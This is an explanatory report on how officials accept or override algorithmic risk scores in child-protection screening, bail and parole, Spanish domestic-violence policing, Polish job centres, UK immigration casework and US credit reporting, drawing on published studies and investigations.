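The outcome data came from statewide hospital records, which neither the staff nor the tool controlled. In the group without scores, there were about 17 injury-related admissions per 100 children after the first 30 days. The rate was 3.4 admissions per 100 lower, or 21%, when staff had access to the score. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 7% of the time (p = 0.068), so the result is suggestive but misses the usual 5% threshold.

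The case for a benefit rests more on an index of six kinds of hospital visit, including injuries, substance exposure and confirmed maltreatment. All six became less common, and the index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had registered the six measures in advance, but not this way of combining them. Other combinations give similar results, with p-values up to 0.10.

The teams got this result by changing which children they investigated. With the score, they chose more of those who later turned up in hospital and fewer of those who stayed healthy. They investigated about as many families as they did without it, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often, so obeying the score does not explain the result. The discussion notes suggest that a quick summary of the family's history let the teams focus more on what had changed in the home.

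This fits the Douglas County transcripts better than it first appears. Counting the decisions a score reverses would miss this effect, because the score influences what people discuss before they decide. When teams see the score may also matter. In the trial, they saw it after hearing the report and then deliberated, while teams in Douglas County had usually made up their minds before they looked. As far as these studies show, no one has compared the two orders in a child-protection agency, so this remains a guess.

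The trial compared staff who had a score with staff who had none. It had no group in which the tool decided alone, which would have been neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills argue that staff with the tool would outperform the tool by itself, but they base this on estimates of what would have happened, not on a direct test.

Their findings on race are even more tentative. Teams with the score investigated fewer of the Black children it rated low risk, and the researchers detected no increase in harm to those children. But the sample included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group in that comparison had 23. An earlier version of the paper also reported a highly statistically significant reduction in differences in harm between social groups, but that result came from a problem with a software command. In the corrected version, the reduction is not statistically significant.

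### What parents can see or correct

Staff hold all the controls in these systems. In the procedure that Kawakami and colleagues describe for Allegheny, the report passes from the caller to the call screener and then to the supervisor, and the parents can't see a score or check the data at any step. They may meet a caseworker before the decision if the supervisor orders a preliminary visit. In the Colorado trial county, families whom the agency screens out often never learn that anyone reported them.

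Parents in Allegheny County could not easily find out what had counted against them. The list of data that the model could have used is public, but the tool's designers agreed with the county not to disclose which items it uses. Staff do correct some information: supervisors fix errors in reports, and researchers saw one caseworker ask another to check that the right relatives were on a file. But a parent who knows that the file names the wrong man depends on staff to notice the mistake.

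One reason to keep parents out at this stage is that a violent parent who learned of the report could pressure the child or the caller. The Amsterdam designers' early notice to the household would be much more dangerous here than in a case about a holiday flat. The argument for keeping parents out is weaker once an investigation is over, when they already know about it and the record will feed into later scores.

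Giving parents access to their data would not have solved the problem in Allegheny. The database fault mostly made scores too low, and parents would have had little reason to complain about a missing report. Correcting the record would not always help a parent whose score is too high, either. Cheng and colleagues saw a file in which a divorced couple had reported each other three times, and nobody had substantiated the claims. Such models rely heavily on a family's past contact with the agency, so these reports may raise the score the next time somebody calls. The calls did take place, so the entries are accurate, and the parents can do little about them unless the person reading the score knows the circumstances.

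## Bail and parole: whether departures from the score improve decisions

Bail decisions allow a clearer test of overrides than child-abuse calls do. A bail score estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or get arrested again before trial, and courts record both for the people they release. Parole agencies also record new arrests. Researchers have used these records to test whether judges and parole officers decide better when they depart from the score. In the most detailed study of bail, most judges did worse than the score alone and a few did better. A study of parole officers found stronger support for overrides, but its method is weaker.

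### From a criminal record to a recommendation

Dozens of US jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest on separate scales from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. As Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Triage Score*, the scores are calculated the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning them into a recommendation on release, bail and monitoring. The same defendant could get different recommendations in two counties.

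Georgia's parole agency uses a score from 1 to 10 to recommend how closely an officer should supervise someone who has left prison. Scores of 1 to 5 call for standard supervision, 6 to 8 for high supervision, and 9 or 10 for specialised supervision.

An override is upward if the decision is stricter than the recommendation, such as cash bail for a defendant recommended for release, and downward if it is more lenient. Rules vary on who may override and for what reasons. In the large mid-Atlantic city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, judges may override for any reason. The pretrial officer who prepares the report may also recommend a departure, but only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. Officers did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention.

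If officials write down their reasons for departing from a score, as Allegheny County required when they overrode a mandatory flag, others can check later which kinds of reasons were good. Angelova and colleagues had to rely partly on a survey to learn what the judges they studied took into account.

### Parole officers in Georgia

For *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) used data on people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. Powell worked for the state agency that supplied the data. They concentrated on 8,352 parolees with scores of 5, 6, 8 or 9, just either side of the points where the recommended supervision changes. Officers overrode the recommendation for 26% of them, 941 upwards and 1,254 downwards. (One of the paper's tables has these two numbers the other way round, but only this version fits its averages.)

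The police rearrested 61% of the parolees within three years. The rearrest rate was 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower after an upward override than when officers followed the score, depending on which other differences the researchers controlled for. Downward overrides made no significant difference.

Assamidanov and Powell say that the agency assigned officers to parolees at random. This could support a strong test, because if strict and lenient officers supervise similar people, any difference in rearrests between their caseloads must come from what the officers do. But the published regression contains no variable for the officer. It compares parolees whose officers overrode the score with those whose officers did not, and the officers chose whom to override.

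The researchers argue that this choice makes their estimate too cautious, because officers would pick the people they considered most likely to reoffend. Their own figures give reason to doubt this. On average, parolees with upward overrides were a year older than those whose officers followed the score and had fewer past arrests for drugs (1.26 against 1.89) and property crimes (1.88 against 2.18), but more convictions for violence. Officers may have worried more about how serious a new crime would be than about how likely one was. If so, the police might have arrested these parolees less often under any level of supervision.

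Even a real reduction in arrests would not show that the officers were good at choosing whom to supervise more closely. An upward override brings closer supervision, which might have helped any parolee. No parolees in the study were randomly assigned extra supervision, so it cannot separate the effect of the officers' judgment from the effect of the supervision. In *Risk Assessment Overrides* (2020), Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues found that officers in the US federal system did not improve predictions by departing from the score. Both findings could be true, since officers who predict no better than the score can still prevent crimes by watching more people closely.

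The result for downward overrides may be more useful to an agency. With all controls included, the rearrest rate for parolees given downward overrides was 1.1 percentage points lower, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points. If the comparison is fair, officers relaxed supervision for more than a thousand people with little or no increase in new arrests.

### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

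The selective-labels problem is more severe in studies of bail than in studies of parole supervision. Parolees can reoffend under any level of supervision, but jailed defendants have no opportunity to miss court or commit a crime outside, so researchers can't observe what they would have done if released.

Angelova and colleagues get around this problem by comparing judges. The court's rota assigned cases almost at random, so judges on the same shifts saw similar defendants. Suppose an algorithm would release 800 of every 1,000 defendants. Some judges would release most of those 800, and others nearly all.

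| Share of the 800 released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|
| 80% (judge A) | 10% |
| 90% (judge B) | 12% |
| 100% (estimate) | 14% |

In this example, the misconduct rate rises by 2 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the release rate. Of the 800 defendants the algorithm would release, an estimated 14%, or about 112 people, would therefore miss court or get arrested. Judge C also releases 800 of her 1,000 defendants, but not the same 800, and 128 of them miss court or get arrested, 16 more than the estimate for the algorithm.

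The comparison has to use the same release rate, because a judge could reduce misconduct by locking more people up. Judges A and B had already detained some of the riskier people among the 800, so the misconduct rate they saw, about 11%, can't be used as the algorithm's result.

The method's weak point is that it extrapolates in a straight line from the observed release rates to 100%. Angelova and colleagues tried several other ways of extrapolating and got similar results. Their data also included judges who released almost everyone with a low score, so the estimates for low-scoring defendants needed little extrapolation.

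### Sixty-two bail judges

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The researchers give the same split in the abstract of the journal version.

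They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than chance. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of these committed misconduct. The estimated rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone, and the expected rate would be the same if they had chosen whom to release at random. These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, so judges detained safer people than they released. This conclusion is uncertain because the margin of error on the 14.7% is about two points, enough to raise the 9% to 20%. The finding that most judges do worse than the algorithm is much firmer.

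Some judges were consistently better than others. A judge's results in the first half of her cases helped predict her results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. The better judges did not override less often, and they did not differ significantly in experience, gender, race or political party. Judges with a past career in the police were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, and no other characteristic stood out.

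The better and weaker judges used the recorded information in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues built models that predicted the judges' decisions from that information alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so whatever else they used helped them. The weaker judges did worse than their model and would have made better decisions by consistently using the recorded information in their usual way.

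Weaker judges gave too much weight to factors such as an out-of-state address, and they set money bail more often. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. In the survey, weaker judges placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, while better judges placed more on mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's ability to pay. The better judges also ordered treatment or counselling more often.

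This seems to conflict with advice from Policy Research Associates, which says that behavioural health problems are not a reason for courts to override a score, since the scores predict equally well for people with and without such problems. It recommends using information about these problems to connect defendants with treatment. A judge who learns of an addiction and releases the defendant to a treatment programme would satisfy both.

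A court could not easily use these findings to decide which judges to trust, because most of the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise, even though the overall split is fairly clear.

### Kentucky's recommendations and the defendant's race

A judge may also follow or override a recommendation for reasons unrelated to the defendant. In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges set no money bail for defendants whose scores fell below a cut-off. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compares decisions before and after the change, on both sides of the cut-off. The recommendation made lenient bail 30–40% more common in marginal cases, but McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that the predictions had not changed.

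Albright thinks the recommendation reduced the blame judges faced for mistakes, because a judge could say she had followed it if a released defendant committed a crime. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang report supporting evidence from elections. Judges up for re-election followed detention recommendations much more often just before the vote, then returned to normal, while pretrial misconduct barely changed.

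Kentucky's judges still overrode many recommendations. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67% after the state made risk assessment mandatory, but it would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. The 4-point rise covers all these defendants, while Albright's larger effect applies to those near the cut-off.

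Albright found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. The Intercept (2020) quoted Megan Stevenson, who studies risk assessment, on the same pattern, saying that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones.

Overrides also differed by race elsewhere. In Georgia, white people made up 43% of the parolees whose officers followed the score but 35% of those with upward overrides. In the mid-Atlantic city, defendants with upward overrides were more likely to be non-white, but they also had more past arrests and convictions. In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff overrides reduced the racial gap that the tool alone would have produced.

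Two defendants with the same score may still differ in ways a judge can see but the score doesn't reflect, so unequal overrides alone don't prove bias. Misconduct after release is a better test. Suppose judges release only the safest Black defendants with a given score, but almost all white defendants with that score. The released Black defendants should then commit less misconduct than the white ones. If judges were instead responding to real differences in risk, the Black and white defendants they found hardest to decide on should have similar rates of misconduct.

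### Two trials of the Public Safety Assessment

Researchers have also run randomised trials in which judges saw the PSA in some cases but not in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) is the first analysis of one such trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, and describes the trial as the first of its kind in a real-world setting.

Randomisation is another solution to the selective-labels problem. Suppose a judge handles 1,000 cases without the score and 1,000 with it. Without it, she sets cash bail for 250 people, and 150 of those she releases commit a new crime. With it, the figures are 240 and 155. She can err by releasing someone who offends or by setting bail for someone who would not have offended, and nobody can count the second kind of error directly.

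But random assignment should give each group about the same number of people who would offend if released. If that number is 200, then without the score the judge set bail for 50 of them and for 200 others who didn't need it. Adding the 150 bad releases gives 350 mistakes. With the score, she made 155 bad releases and 195 unnecessary bail decisions, also 350 mistakes. If the true number is 220, both totals fall to 330. The researchers can therefore tell that the score didn't change the total number of mistakes, without knowing what that total was.

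In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyze interim data from 1,891 cases in Dane County. They report that showing judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) did not significantly improve their decisions, though it made them agree with its recommendation slightly more often. The PSA alone would have been worse than the judge at predicting who would miss a court date or commit a new violent crime, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have done neither.

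In the newer trial, held in four Utah counties, judges departed from the PSA in the opposite direction. The table shows the share of all cases in which officials overrode a recommendation they had seen.

| Place | Upward overrides | Downward overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, bail | 7.4% | 17.1% |
| Utah, bail | 46.1% | 5.6% |
| Mid-Atlantic city, bail | About 10% | About 9% |
| Georgia, parolees near a cut-off | 11% | 15% |

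These rates are a poor measure of judges' skill. Even if a judge ranks defendants exactly as the score does, a strict recommendation will produce many downward overrides and a lenient one will produce many upward overrides.

The same problem affects the finding that the PSA did worse than the judge in Dane County. Without seeing the score, the judge set cash bail in 25% of cases, while the PSA recommended it in 36%. With a more lenient threshold, the PSA might have done as well as the judge. Angelova and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the release rate, so their study is better evidence on whether judges or the algorithm predict more accurately, though the Dane County trial better shows what happened when a court introduced the score.

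Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (*Man and Machine*, 2026) conclude from the wider literature that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Private information or noise

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a simple way to compare the two explanations for overrides. A score uses only recorded facts, such as age and past convictions. A judge can also use relevant unrecorded facts, such as a defendant's remorse, but irrelevant influences, such as her own fatigue, may affect her too. An override improves the decision if the unrecorded facts help more than the irrelevant influences hurt.

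Risk scores leave room for private information to help. In one review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six pretrial tools had AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. An AUC of 0.7 means that if one defendant will commit misconduct and another won't, the tool gives the first a higher score 70% of the time. The better judges in the mid-Atlantic city show that some people can use information the tool misses.

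For most of the mid-Atlantic judges, noise in their decisions outweighed the benefit of their private information. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) adds a reason to doubt that such information plays a large part in ordinary bail decisions, because simple decision trees with only a few cues could reproduce those decisions accurately. A judge may still know something important in a few exceptional cases. How much she can learn also matters. The mid-Atlantic judges usually decided from the file before meeting the defendant, so they had less private information than a judge who holds a proper hearing.

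A direct test would randomly block some of judges' overrides. When judges wanted to detain defendants whom the score recommended releasing, the court would release a random share of those defendants and record any misconduct. More misconduct among them than among other released defendants with the same scores would suggest that the judges had detected risk the score missed, rather than adding noise. The court would have to exclude cases in which a judge feared serious violence, which are also the cases where the judge's private information might matter most. Randomly giving judges extra information, such as a defendant's plan for getting to court, would be easier to defend and would test whether they can use it.

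Both tests measure how well a judge predicts misconduct. Imai and colleagues argue that she also needs to know what effect her decision would have. Cash bail may prevent one defendant from committing a crime, make no difference to another, and make a third more likely to offend. A judge could therefore be right to release someone with a high and perfectly accurate score if she has good reason to think that bail would not make him less likely to offend. The Georgia study also does not show whom the extra supervision helped.

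### Disputing an entry before the judge decides

A defendant has a better chance of finding an error in a PSA score than in many other scores, because the printout lists all nine inputs and the events in his criminal history that produced them. He or his lawyer could spot a conviction that belongs to somebody else. Utah's software also produces no PSA for a defendant if it can't read his record from another state. This avoids a mistake made in Allegheny, where missing records made a family look safer.

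A judge may decide on bail before the defendant or his lawyer can point out an error. Judges in Utah make the first decision from paper files, without a hearing. A later hearing may change that decision, but a defendant who can't pay his bail may wait for that hearing in jail. The mid-Atlantic city holds a hearing, but the judge has usually decided by then. The defendant appears by video from jail, the hearing generally lasts less than five minutes, and the judge typically asks no questions.

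One false entry can matter a great deal for a defendant close to a cut-off. The mid-Atlantic algorithm assigns up to 30 points for the risk of a new arrest, then converts the total into a score from 1 to 6, where 6 means a recommendation to detain. The share of defendants released falls by nearly 14 percentage points between scores of 5 and 6, so a conviction recorded in error could lead to a defendant's detention if it adds the last point needed for a 6. The judge sees only the final score, but she has the list of factors and could recalculate it if told about the mistake.

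According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the maker of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use, publishes little about how the tool works, and researchers have had to reconstruct its method from the outside. Someone who can prove that COMPAS used a false fact about him may therefore still be unable to show how much that fact changed his score.

An override is a better remedy than a correction when an entry is true but misleading, as with the unproven reports in Allegheny. Kentucky's tool, for example, treated people without a permanent address as likely to miss court. Shameka Parrish-Wright, who ran the Bail Project's work there, told The Intercept that her homeless clients returned to court with the organisation's help.

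## Spanish police, Polish job centres and British immigration staff: overrides that are seldom used

Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, but some officials override software far less often. Spanish police reportedly keep about 95% of the risk levels that software assigns to women who report a violent partner. Counsellors in Polish job centres reportedly changed fewer than 1% of the categories that software gave to jobseekers. Both groups were allowed to disagree with the software. Their low override rates may mean that human review is a token step, but they can also have other causes, such as accurate scores.

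### VioGén: from a questionnaire to police protection

Spain's interior ministry has run the VioGén system since July 2007 to track cases of violence against women by current or former partners. By January 2025, police had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which contains the current police protocol. The revised platform, VioGén-2, dates from October 2024, and the protocol took effect in mid-2025, according to the Ministry of Territorial Policy's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025).

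After a report of violence, an officer fills in a form. Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) quotes a New York Times description of the earlier version, which had 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the man had used a weapon or shown controlling behaviour and whether there were money problems. The formula gives more weight to answers that research has linked to repeat violence. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has run VioGén since its early stages, explained this weighting in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* but would not disclose the exact formula. The current version does not learn from new cases, and its cut-off points stay fixed while it is in use.

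VioGén-2 assigns one of four levels. Each level obliges the police to take certain measures, in addition to those for the levels below it.

| Level | Examples of what police must do | Next reassessment if nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Give the woman emergency numbers and safety advice, and stay in contact | Within 90 days, or 60 if court measures are in force |
| Medium | Check occasionally on her home, her workplace and her children's school | Within 30 days |
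| High | Check often, at random times, on the man's movements, and ask prosecutors to have him tracked electronically | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | Guard her permanently and monitor the man's movements intensively | Within 72 hours |

A great deal can depend on the risk level. In Madrid in 2022, VioGén rated Lobna Hemid at low risk. The police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her attacker spent that night in custody and was released the next day. Seven weeks later he stabbed her to death and killed himself.

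### A level that officers can only raise

Officers may raise the risk level that VioGén assigns if they notice signs of danger that the form does not cover, but they may not lower it. The same rule applies at every reassessment. According to AlgorithmWatch, officers could also increase the score by hand in the older system.

The one-way rule guards against officers underestimating a danger. A woman may underestimate it too, and the protocol warns officers that victims often justify the man's behaviour or play down the harm. But an officer who is convinced that a high rating is mistaken must still have colleagues check on the man, which leaves those colleagues less time for other cases.

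Officers can raise the risk level VioGén assigns but cannot lower it, so the acceptance rate overstates how often they agree with it. Suppose officers disagree with the level in 100 of 1,000 cases, and think it is too low in half of those and too high in the other half. They can change only the 50 they think are too low, so the records show 95% acceptance although officers agreed with 90% of the levels. Cases at extreme risk always count as accepted because there is no higher level to choose.

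Officers can also change the result without overriding it, because they choose the answers on the form. They can complete the first form as often as necessary, for up to 72 hours, before the final version goes to the court. If a neighbour tells an officer that the man used a knife, the officer can change "not known" to "yes", and VioGén may assign a higher level. This is an input correction, so a count of overrides would not include it.

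Officers can also reduce protection by closing a case. They may close a low-risk case if no court measures are in force and they judge that the conditions for another attack are absent. They may close a case at any risk level while something, such as the man's imprisonment, makes a new attack practically impossible.

The women have had much less influence. From 2018 onwards Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, offered the interior ministry a free and confidential audit several times, but the ministry did not take it up. In 2021 Eticas began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation and reverse-engineered the system. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that 80% of the women interviewed had problems with VioGén and that only 35% of women knew their score. One participant said a policeman gave her the questionnaire, left her alone with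 it and came back now and then to hurry her. Another had not known there was a score. Both accounts appear in an article reposted on the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI failures.

The 2025 protocol forbids the first of these practices. Only officers may complete the form, and they should check the information with several sources, such as witnesses and relatives. They must also tell the woman her risk level and the main indicators behind it. She can then point out anything they have missed, and they must reassess her case when new information could affect the risk. She can therefore correct the data indirectly, provided officers follow the protocol.

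### What the 95% can and cannot show

Eticas concludes from the 95% acceptance rate that the decision on protection is being left to an algorithm. AlgorithmWatch traces the same figure to a 2014 study. Officials also told the New York Times, in an investigation that the AI Incident Database reposted, that the rate was about 95% and that they train police to overrule VioGén when the evidence requires it. The ministry revised its protocol in 2016, 2019 and 2025, so a rate from 2014 is poor evidence of how officers use the current version.

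Even if officers had raised the risk level in 5% of all 7.1 million assessments, they would have done so about 355,000 times.

The best-known argument that officers should override more often comes from homicides. According to the New York Times, a judicial review covered 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of whom it had rated at negligible or low risk. But Martinez, Garcia and colleagues point out in *Policía predictiva* that most cases in VioGén have low ratings anyway. Suppose 90,000 women have a low rating and 10,000 a high one, and that partners kill 1 in 10,000 of the first group and 6 in 10,000 of the second. Nine women with low ratings and six with high ratings would die. Women with low ratings would account for 60% of the deaths, even though those with high ratings were six times as likely to be killed.

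The 55 cases alone therefore do not show that the police trusted VioGén too much. That depends on how many of the files contained a warning that an attentive officer could have acted on. Figures on repeat violence are also hard to interpret, because police protect women with high ratings more closely. Martinez and colleagues mention scarce data suggesting that using VioGén reduces repeat violence.

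There is better evidence that the lowest rating was misleading. According to interior ministry figures, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those rated at low risk, reported further harm. The ministry abolished the negligible level in the 2025 protocol, partly because some of these women had later suffered attacks, a few of them potentially serious. Officers could have raised individual ratings, but only the ministry could change what the rating meant for everyone. Women rated at low risk still receive mainly advice and contact.

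### Poland's three profiles

In May 2014, Poland's labour ministry began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. A jobseeker's profile determined which programmes the local job centre could offer, such as job placement, vocational training or an apprenticeship, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*.

The software combined recorded data with 15 more items from an interview. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute, some questions sounded open but had a fixed set of answers. For "What is the main obstacle for returning to the job market", the counsellor had to choose one of 22. The resulting score put 2% of unemployed people in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. People in profile III were less likely to get help, and AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, people with disabilities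 and rural residents were more likely to be placed in that profile.

The ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its set answers from jobseekers. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains that the ministry presented this as protection against abuse. The worry resembles the one about dishonest hosts in Amsterdam. But hiding the answers also prevented honest jobseekers from correcting mistakes. Suppose a father says he can't start work before nine because the nursery is closed, and the counsellor picks an answer that suggests he does not want a job. He doesn't know that she is choosing from set answers, so he can't correct her choice.

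The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, collected statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people. It recommended giving jobseekers a right to appeal against their profile. Without one, many complained under general administrative law.

Counsellors could change a profile, but reportedly did so in fewer than 1% of cases. Trust in the tool is an unlikely explanation, because in the government's own evaluation 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Some of them may have meant that the profiles did not help anyone find a job, rather than that the profiles were wrong. Counsellors could also have influenced a profile before the software calculated it, by choosing a different one of the 22 answers. The override rate does not include such choices, so it may understate the counsellors'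 influence.

The system ended over a more formal objection. The government had decided which data the tool would use, and the Human Rights Commissioner argued before the Constitutional Tribunal that parliament should have set this out in law. The Tribunal ruled against the arrangement in 2018, and *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020) dates the end of the tool to 2019. The main objection did not depend on how often counsellors overrode the profiles.

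### IPIC: explain a rejection, but not an acceptance

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which migrants' cases staff should deal with next, and how. It uses rules rather than a published score. The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator for data protection and freedom of information, that each rule includes or excludes certain conditions and produces a recommendation for the next immigration action to consider.

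Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained training materials and other documents after a year of freedom of information requests. The group reports in *Automating the hostile environment* that officials must explain why if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it. It argues that officials with tough targets and a backlog of cases will be tempted to approve recommendations without examining them. It gives no figure for how often officials reject recommendations, so the documents show an incentive to accept them but not that overrides are rare.

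Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance, which Privacy International sees as a second push towards accepting recommendations. Whatever the Home Office intended, an official has less time to undo an acceptance she regrets, even though accepting a bad recommendation may lead to action against someone.

The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC saves staff from searching for the next suitable action or record, leaving them more time for casework. On this account, the tool finds cases and officials still consider what to do about them. This fairly answers the charge that software makes the decisions, but not the complaint about unequal effort, because officials can have the final say and still find one answer much easier to give than the other.

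The Home Office refused to say exactly which decisions IPIC makes recommendations about, because it thought migrants would submit false information to get favourable results. Privacy International calls this illogical, since people can't manipulate a system just by knowing what kinds of recommendation it makes. The training materials mention deportations, conditions of immigration bail and the EU Settlement Scheme, under which EU citizens can stay in Britain. When the ICO, the regulator, ruled on a request for IPIC's rules in *Home Office* (2024), it found that the Home Office could lawfully withhold parts of them to protect the operation of immigration controls.

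Migrants have no comparable control. Privacy International found that the Home Office does not tell them about IPIC or how it uses their data, so they have no reason to look for errors. It also points to thousands of cases in which people were listed under the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. An official may be the only person able to notice such an error before anyone acts on it. According to Computer Weekly, Privacy International filed a 94-page complaint with the ICO in August 2025 about IPIC and another tool, used to review electronic monitoring.

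### Why officials accept results they doubt

The extra effort of rejecting a recommendation could lead a caseworker to accept some that she thinks are probably wrong. Suppose it takes her 10 minutes to explain a rejection, and she minds a wrong decision, in either direction, as much as losing an hour. If she thinks a recommendation has a probability p of being wrong, accepting it means an average loss of 60p minutes, and rejecting it means an average loss of 60(1 − p) + 10 minutes. She will reject it only if p is above 70/120, or about 58%. If she didn't have to explain rejections, her cut-off would be 50%.

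Now suppose she minds a wrong decision only as much as losing 10 minutes, because she never meets the migrants and nobody checks her acceptances. If p is the probability that a recommendation is wrong, her expected loss is 10p minutes from accepting it and 10(1 − p) + 10 minutes from rejecting it, so rejecting is never the better choice. She accepts everything, including recommendations she is almost certain are wrong. The same rule makes little difference to an official who cares about mistakes, but it can stop one who doesn't from rejecting anything.

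This doesn't mean agencies should stop asking officials to explain overrides. Supervisors in Allegheny County overrode many of the mistaken flags even though they had to document each override. An agency could bring the effort of accepting a score closer to that of overriding it by also asking officials to explain a random sample of the scores they accept, although some would probably respond with stock phrases.

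Time pressure would discourage overrides even if accepting and overriding a recommendation took the same effort. An official can accept a recommendation without reading the file, but she usually has to read the file to discover that the recommendation is wrong. If her target leaves no time for this, she will miss recommendations she ought to reject.

Officials may not be able to spot a mistake from the data they have. If IPIC relies on a record with the wrong immigration status, an official who checks the recommendation against the same record will find no discrepancy. Spanish police may have a similar problem when they answer many questions with "not known". Under the 2025 protocol, they are supposed to give fewer such answers, which should improve both the rating and their ability to question it. Polish counsellors were better able to spot mistakes because they had just spoken to the jobseeker.

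If a Spanish officer leaves a low rating unchanged and the man attacks again, she can point to the tool, as a Kentucky judge who followed a recommendation can, but her superiors can ask why she did not raise it. Fear of blame should therefore lead some officers to raise ratings, but the extra work gives them a reason not to. Raising a case from high to extreme obliges the police to guard the woman permanently, and if the officer's unit lacks the staff, she has to take the matter to her superiors and record the problem. This workload may keep down the number of upward overrides, though none of the published figures on VioGén separates its effect from those of other factors.

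### Two agencies with the same override rate

A low override rate could come from careful staff using a good tool, since officials have little reason to depart from a score that is usually right, or from inattentive staff using a bad tool. The table compares two invented agencies.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 60 | 300 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
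| Overrides that corrected a mistake | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong recommendations left in place | 15 | 255 |

Both agencies accept 95% of recommendations, and nine in ten of their overrides are justified. Agency A's staff correct 75% of the tool's mistakes, while agency B's staff correct 15%. Neither the override rate nor an inspection of only the overridden cases would reveal this difference, so an inspector would have to examine some of the accepted cases.

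A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. If agency B bought a better tool that made only 60 mistakes, and its staff still noticed 15% of them, justified overrides would drop from 45 to 9 even though the staff were as careful as before. An agency should therefore not set its staff a target for overrides, because they could meet it by rejecting sound recommendations.

The override rate is more informative alongside independent evidence of the tool's mistakes. Allegheny's database fault provided such evidence, but nothing comparable is available for Spain, Poland or Britain. The Polish figures come closest to suggesting that the override was a token control, because many job centres disliked the tool yet counsellors rarely changed its results. However, they do not show how many profiles were wrong.

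An override rate of exactly zero would be much harder to defend. Even if a tool is wrong in only 1% of 10,000 cases and staff correct just one in ten of its mistakes, they should still make about 10 overrides. If the mistakes are unrelated, the chance that staff would make no overrides is less than 1 in 20,000.

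## Credit reports: disputing the data behind a score

American borrowers can check most of the data behind their credit scores, whereas migrants can't check the data behind IPIC's recommendations. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets borrowers read their credit reports, dispute anything that looks wrong and have the credit bureau investigate it free of charge. This is probably the longest-running large system in which people correct the inputs to a risk score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, estimates that Equifax receives about 765,000 disputes a month and Experian over a million (the third national bureau is TransUnion).

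### From a wrong entry to a new score

Lenders and debt collectors send credit bureaus data about their customers. The bureaus sell the resulting reports to lenders, landlords and employers. A scoring model, such as one from the company FICO, turns a report into a score.

Suppose a borrower called Dana owed a card company $5,000. She lost her job, and the company agreed to accept $3,000 and write off the rest. Her credit report still shows $2,000 overdue, and a bank has just refused her a car loan. The table shows her dispute at each step the law requires. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) against Equifax describes most of these steps.

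| Step | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The bank tells Dana that she can get a free copy of the report it used | With the refusal |
| Dispute | She disputes the $2,000 online, by phone or by post, and can attach the settlement letter | None |
| Coding | The bureau chooses a code for her complaint and sends it to the card company, with all the relevant information she supplied | 5 business days |
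| Lender's check | The card company investigates and replies with a code meaning accurate, change or delete | In time for the bureau's decision |
| Decision | The bureau keeps, corrects or deletes the entry | 30 days from the dispute, or 45 if she sends more evidence in the meantime |
| Notice | The bureau sends her the result and a report based on the revised file | 5 business days |
| New score | The next lender to ask receives a score calculated from the revised file | None |

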